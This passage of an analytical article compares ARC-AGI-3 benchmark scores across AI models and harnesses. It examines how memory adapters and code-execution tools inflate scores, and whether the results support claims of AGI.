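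TNW's corrected comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Both scores come from the Standard harness and the Semi-Private games. ARC Prize tested Sol in July, after announcing the new prompt and the April scoring changes. Astra's score is about eight times as high, which TNW calls an enormous jump even after the correction.

A comparison in which both models used the adapter would be just as valid, but Sol has no official adapter score. The index still listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in late November, so ARC Prize had apparently not retested it. OpenAI may have published an estimate. In a comment on launch day, intenex quoted a note from OpenAI's scorecard that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the Responses API harness. OpenAI's footnote on the harness contains no such sentence. Forlini found that OpenAI kept changing figures on the page after publishing it, so OpenAI may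 have removed the note, but intenex's comment is the only evidence that the note existed.

The estimate is plausible in any case. Sol's score on the Public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings. Its Semi-Private score would reach about 22% if it rose by the same factor, or about 33% if it rose by the same number of points.

| Comparison | Astra's harness | Sol's harness | Astra's lead |
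|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% against 7.8% | Provider Adapter | Standard | 92 points |
| 62.7% against 7.8% | Standard | Standard | 55 points |
| 99.9% against about 30% | Provider Adapter | Provider Adapter (estimate) | About 70 points |

Astra is far ahead in every row, but the mixed comparison overstates its progress over Sol by somewhere between 20 and 40 points. The row in OpenAI's table that includes Claude Opus 5 has the same flaw, because Opus 5's 30.2% dates from July, before the adapter existed. Franzen warned on launch day that the comparison with other models "isn't straightforward" for this reason.

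intenex suspected that OpenAI left Sol's official score in the table because correcting it would have meant raising the score of Opus 5 as well. That is a guess about motives. OpenAI could have avoided the problem without estimating anything, by adding a second row with Astra's 62.7%.

### Whether the scores support a claim of AGI

Reports differ on how far OpenAI went in claiming AGI. Franzen wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". But Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI made no official declaration. According to Bauschard, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to believe the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day look back on Astra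 as its start.

Bauschard's account fits the launch page better. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model there but doesn't call it AGI. TNW's opening claim that OpenAI "declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score" ties the declaration too closely to the score. Brockman's remark was a judgement about a moment in history, which Bauschard distinguishes from a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed.

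Others did draw that conclusion from the benchmark. intenex argued that the original harness handicapped models unreasonably, and that a model and harness that score near the maximum on the most famous test of progress towards AGI "must still be effectively AGI". The first point is a fair version of OpenAI's objection, but the second depends on the benchmark being a sufficient test of AGI, which ARC Prize has never claimed it is.

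ARC Prize repeated in its post that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are narrow. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called Astra's success impressive but expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

ARC Prize bases its refusal to call Astra AGI entirely on what the games leave out. It doesn't cite the 62.7% as a second reason, even though it believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. It treats the benchmark as cleared, so it would presumably have refused even if both scores had been 99.9%.

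Neither score shows that Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. A puzzle game with moving coloured blocks can't show whether a model outperforms people at most jobs. ARC Prize's definition requires the ability to learn any skill a person can learn. The 135 games are relevant to that definition but cover only a small part of the range of skills.

In its 2024 post on o3, ARC Prize also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It evidently thinks there is still a gap between people and AI to measure, since, according to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

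## What other models and other harnesses show

The Standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others', which suggests that ARC Prize is only partly right to say it allows a "consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". Astra's two scores can't show this on their own because they come from one company's model, but by early December 2026 ARC Prize had also scored models from Anthropic and Google under both conditions.

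### Four models with both scores

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. In an article about them, Faisal gives Standard scores for three models newer than GPT-6 Astra. Their adapter scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's results index. Official scores come from the 55 Semi-Private games.

| Model | Date in the index | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
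|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.72% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 70.3% | 100.00% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.46% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's index doesn't label the harness used for each score, so the higher scores need checking. Faisal identifies Argon's score (which he rounds to 97.5%) and GPT-6.2 Astra's as adapter scores. Fable 5.2's 97.72% must also be an adapter score, because ARC Prize has only two official conditions and the model scored 81.2% in the other one, Standard.

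Fable 5.2's Standard score of 81.2% was the highest of any model in early December, so every index entry above that must come from an adapter run. These entries include OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon, but Faisal gives no Standard score for it, so it is unclear whether it scores better than Argon on the shared interface.

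Lower entries are harder to classify. Claude Opus 5's 30.16% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% are Standard scores from July. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% is probably an adapter score, because a Standard score that high would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads it by 12 points on the older ARC-AGI-2. The 35.00% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could be either. Rankings based on this column therefore reflect differences between harnesses as well as between models.

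### How the order changes

Under the Standard harness, the scores of the four models in the table span 31 points, and Fable 5.2 leads. With adapters, all four score within three points of 100%, and Fable 5.2 drops to third, behind both OpenAI models.

The models' ranking by adapter score means very little. Six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Carbon, scored between 96.37% and 100%, a range equivalent to two of the 55 games. GPT-6 Astra's own adapter scores varied by almost that much across reasoning efforts.

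The Standard order is more informative but still inexact. Using the earlier, generous estimate of noise in Astra's runs, Fable 5.2's 10.9-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is about 1.3 standard deviations, so a second pair of runs could reverse it. Its 31.4-point lead over Argon is about 3.7 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to luck in individual games.

The best models still get clearly different scores with the Standard harness but no longer do with the adapter, which gives ARC Prize a practical reason to keep the Standard harness. But those differences are useful only if they reflect the ability that readers care about.

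Faisal says one lesson of the results is that the software around an agent can change its score as much as the model can. That is true of these four, since switching harnesses changed Argon's score by 47.7 points, more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the four Standard scores.

### Why Fable 5.2 loses less than Argon

Fable 5.2 and Argon differ by 0.26 points (about a seventh of what one game is worth) with adapters, but by more than 31 points under the Standard harness.

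One explanation is that Fable 5.2 is better at the games, but the adapter scores don't show it because both models are close to the maximum. Fable 5.2 might understand the games faster or need fewer moves, so losing its reasoning every turn would do less harm.

The other explanation is that Fable 5.2 writes better notes. GPT and Gemini models tended to write almost no notes before ARC Prize revised its prompt in June. The GPT and Gemini models in the table still have larger gaps than Fable 5.2, which would make sense if the new prompt only partly changed the habit.

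Scores on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't test memory across turns, weakly support the same conclusion. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, GPT-6 at 95.0%, Fable 5.2 at 93.8% and Argon at 91.3%. The models rank in the same order with the adapters, and Fable 5.2 ranks first only with the Standard harness. But the differences are small, two orderings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and each GPT entry covers a family of models.

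Both explanations are probably partly true. ARC Prize could clarify this by publishing action counts for the adapter runs, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.2 needed far fewer actions than Argon even with an adapter, it would be the better player, and its notes would explain less of its Standard lead. Researchers could also have Argon continue Public games from notes that Fable 5.2 had written. A large improvement would show that Argon's own notes had been holding it back.

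The size of a gap also depends on the model's score under the Standard harness, so it isn't a good measure of a company's adapter. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under the Standard harness, so it could gain at most 18.8 points, and it gained 16.5. Argon gained three times as much, mainly because it started much lower.

### What an identical interface leaves unequal

Besides note-taking, the speed of a provider's service can affect a Standard score, because a model on a slower service makes fewer moves within the 12-hour limit, even if it plays just as well.

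Interrupted runs cause a similar problem. ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as incorrect, so a run that stopped after 45 of the 55 games could score at most 81.8%. The results index wouldn't show whether the other ten games were lost to a service failure or were too hard for the model.

Interruptions can't have lowered the adapter scores in the table by much. A run missing two whole games couldn't have reached even Argon's 97.46%. Interruptions could have lowered the Standard scores by much more, and longer runs give a service more time to fail. ARC Prize's index would be more useful if it listed how many games each run completed.

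Comparisons with the older models that ARC Prize didn't retest have a further weakness, because those models played with the earlier prompt. All four models in the table came after the prompt changed.

In July, The Decoder asked whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older API. This is less of a concern for the autumn scores, because the version of the harness that Lencevicius examined in September discards every model's hidden reasoning. Fable 5.2 therefore shouldn't have had access to something that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked.

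The Standard harness therefore compares like for like how well models play from their own notes within a time limit, but it compares how well they learn the games much more roughly. Argon's 49.8% is a fair measure of its play under those conditions, but it is misleading as a measure of learning, because Argon lost less than three points when its reasoning was retained.

### Models that still score low

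Memory features don't guarantee a high score, as the results of weaker models show. In ARC Prize's index, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, from early October, scored 2.82%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. All three results came after ARC Prize promised to report both harnesses.

If ARC Prize kept that promise and lists each model's higher score, Haiku 5.5 failed at nearly everything even with an adapter. It would then resemble GPT-5.6 Sol, which still scored under 40% on the Public games with OpenAI's memory features. If ARC Prize ran Haiku only under the Standard harness, we can't infer much from its 2.82% about how it would score with an adapter. Because the labels are missing, we can't tell which is true.

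The first reading is plausible because better memory only preserves what a model has already worked out, so it wouldn't help a model that never discovers what the buttons in s5i5 do.

### What code tools add

Some harnesses also let the model write and run programs, which neither official harness does by default. This changes the task in two ways.

The model can store the whole game in a file and search it for an exact frame 300 turns later, long after rolling truncation would have deleted that frame.

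Second, the model can practise without using any actions. In s5i5, it could write a small program that imitates the mechanisms, have the program try thousands of sequences of clicks, and then play only the shortest one that works. RHAE doesn't count the trial runs. People playing in ARC Prize's test centre had to do the same search in their heads.

The program will be wrong if the model misunderstands the rules, so several harnesses require the model to check it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists systems submitted by outside researchers, includes one called Retrodict. It logs every frame, and the model can't use a theory about the rules to take real actions until the theory reproduces what has already happened in the game. Another, OPINE-World, uses two agents. One plays while the other rewrites a copy of the game's engine and looks for cases where the copy is wrong.

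### The Duke harness and the Public games

The best-known early example is the Duke harness, which lets a model search the game's log and run its own scripts. ARC Prize reported in April that the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but made no difference on bp35.

ARC Prize took this as a sign of overfitting. That may be part of it, but two games are too few to tell. Searching a log is a general technique, and bp35 is unusually hard for people too. Opus 4.6 may have failed there because it never found the rules, in which case a complete log wouldn't have helped.

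The same harness appears to be on the community leaderboard as the Read-Grep-Bash Agent, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, with a score of 50.2% on the full Public set. According to Faisal, Fox and co-authors later won first place in ARC Prize's paper competition with a method that gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

Other teams went much further during the summer. All the scores below come from the 25 Public games.

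| Harness | Date listed | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 13 March | 50.2% | Not given |
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| OPINE-World | 1 July | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Tycho's 100% score has the same date as OpenAI's post reporting 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games. Systems with code tools had solved the Public set five weeks before Astra came out, while the best score from OpenAI's own memory settings was still well below half.

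Tools alone don't explain the high scores. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw to play the games with memory and code execution, and it scored only 5.2%. The leaderboard doesn't list the model behind each of these systems, so readers can't tell from it how much of the difference between 5.2% and 100% comes from the model and how much from how the harness uses the tools.

ARC Prize requires submissions to be general-purpose and reproducible, but submitters report their own scores, and ARC Prize checks ARC-AGI-3 entries only in exceptional cases. Submitters can also play the Public games as often as they like while building a system. ARC Prize illustrates the risk with its own entry, the Human Intelligence Harness, which scored 95.3% with "maximum human intelligence" built in.

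Tycho's 100% on the Public games and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the Semi-Private games are different achievements. Tycho could run code, and its developers could study the games beforehand, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra played unpublished games. Faisal's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% is true only of the official tests.

### Astra with PRO-LONG

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from a team that had helped ARC Prize look for weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3. PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run its own code. ARC Prize reports that Astra built a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the game's state and search for a plan. In longer runs, it wrote small software libraries.

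ARC Prize's example is tu93, a Public game set in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra's tools grew with the game:

- `maze_solver.py` found routes through the maze.
- `combat_solver.py` added the rules for fighting guards.
- `patrol_solver.py` predicted where the patrols would move.
- `sync_state.py` compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

The last program matters most for a game without instructions. If a patrol turns left when the model's program predicted a right turn, the mismatch reveals the faulty rule before a long plan depends on it.

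ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so we can't tell how much the sandbox helped. Astra had almost no room to improve on the Semi-Private games, where it had already reached 99.9% without running any code. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In a footnote, it says it saw no evidence of Astra trying to break out of the sandbox.

### Claude Opus 5 with outside harnesses

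Claude Opus 5 is a better test of what tools can do, because its official score was only 30.16%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 solved every level with its harness.

The harness writes the latest board to one text file and adds it to another that holds the game's history. The model searches the history, runs scripts, checks the results and queues its next moves. When the queue is empty, the harness calls the model again. Strands Agents describe the tools as basic ones for searching text, handling files and running commands. They also report that Opus 5 scored 100% with AVO, a harness from NVIDIA.

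These scores almost certainly come from the 25 Public games, since outsiders don't have the Semi-Private ones, so the rise from 30% to nearly 100% is inexact. But the difference between the two sets likely explains far less than the full rise of about 70 points. Even if the makers had tuned their harnesses to the Public games, Opus 5 probably understood far more than its official score reflected.

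Strands Agents has a product to promote, and its comparison with OpenAI is unfair. It says that Astra "needed a custom harness" to reach 99.99%. ARC Prize's figure is 99.9%, and the adapter used to get it only turned on memory features that OpenAI offers to every developer. The Strands harness helped Opus 5 considerably more, by giving it a searchable history and the ability to run code.

It is also unclear how much of Opus 5's improvement came from better memory and how much from running code. ARC Prize's index has no adapter score for Opus 5, and an adapter run on the Public games would help separate the two. If Opus 5 scored 90% with Anthropic's memory features alone, code would account for little of the improvement.

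### Small models in the open competition

ARC Prize also runs a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so the commercial models in the results index can't take part. Kaggle scores aren't comparable with Public set scores because the competition's games are hidden, and the computing limits make them a poor match for the official Semi-Private scores.

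Even so, the results were high. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The team had also won the competition's first milestone prize, which ran until the end of June, with a system called The Duck. The Duck used a small open-source model that played by writing Python in a live session, with the game state loaded as variables. ARC Prize compares this design to the Duke harness.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. ("Public" means that anyone can see the ranking and doesn't refer to the Public set.) This score is higher than Tufa Labs' final result, but the two come from different rankings, so the difference doesn't show that the system was better.

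Frieder's system ran an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to play. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the context window fills.

These files resemble the visible notes of the Standard harness, except that nothing deletes them. An agent that writes down a rule can read it again hours later, and a list of rejected ideas keeps it from wasting moves on repeated mistakes. Frieder's result suggests that written notes can support good play if they last, even in a model small enough to run on one card. It doesn't prove that lasting notes would make a model play well under the Standard harness, because Frieder's agents could also run code.

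Training also contributed. One of Frieder's final entries switched after six hours to a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. Preparing a system this thoroughly for one kind of game is close to what ARC Prize called domain-specific overfitting in April. The competition allows it, however, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games. Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.
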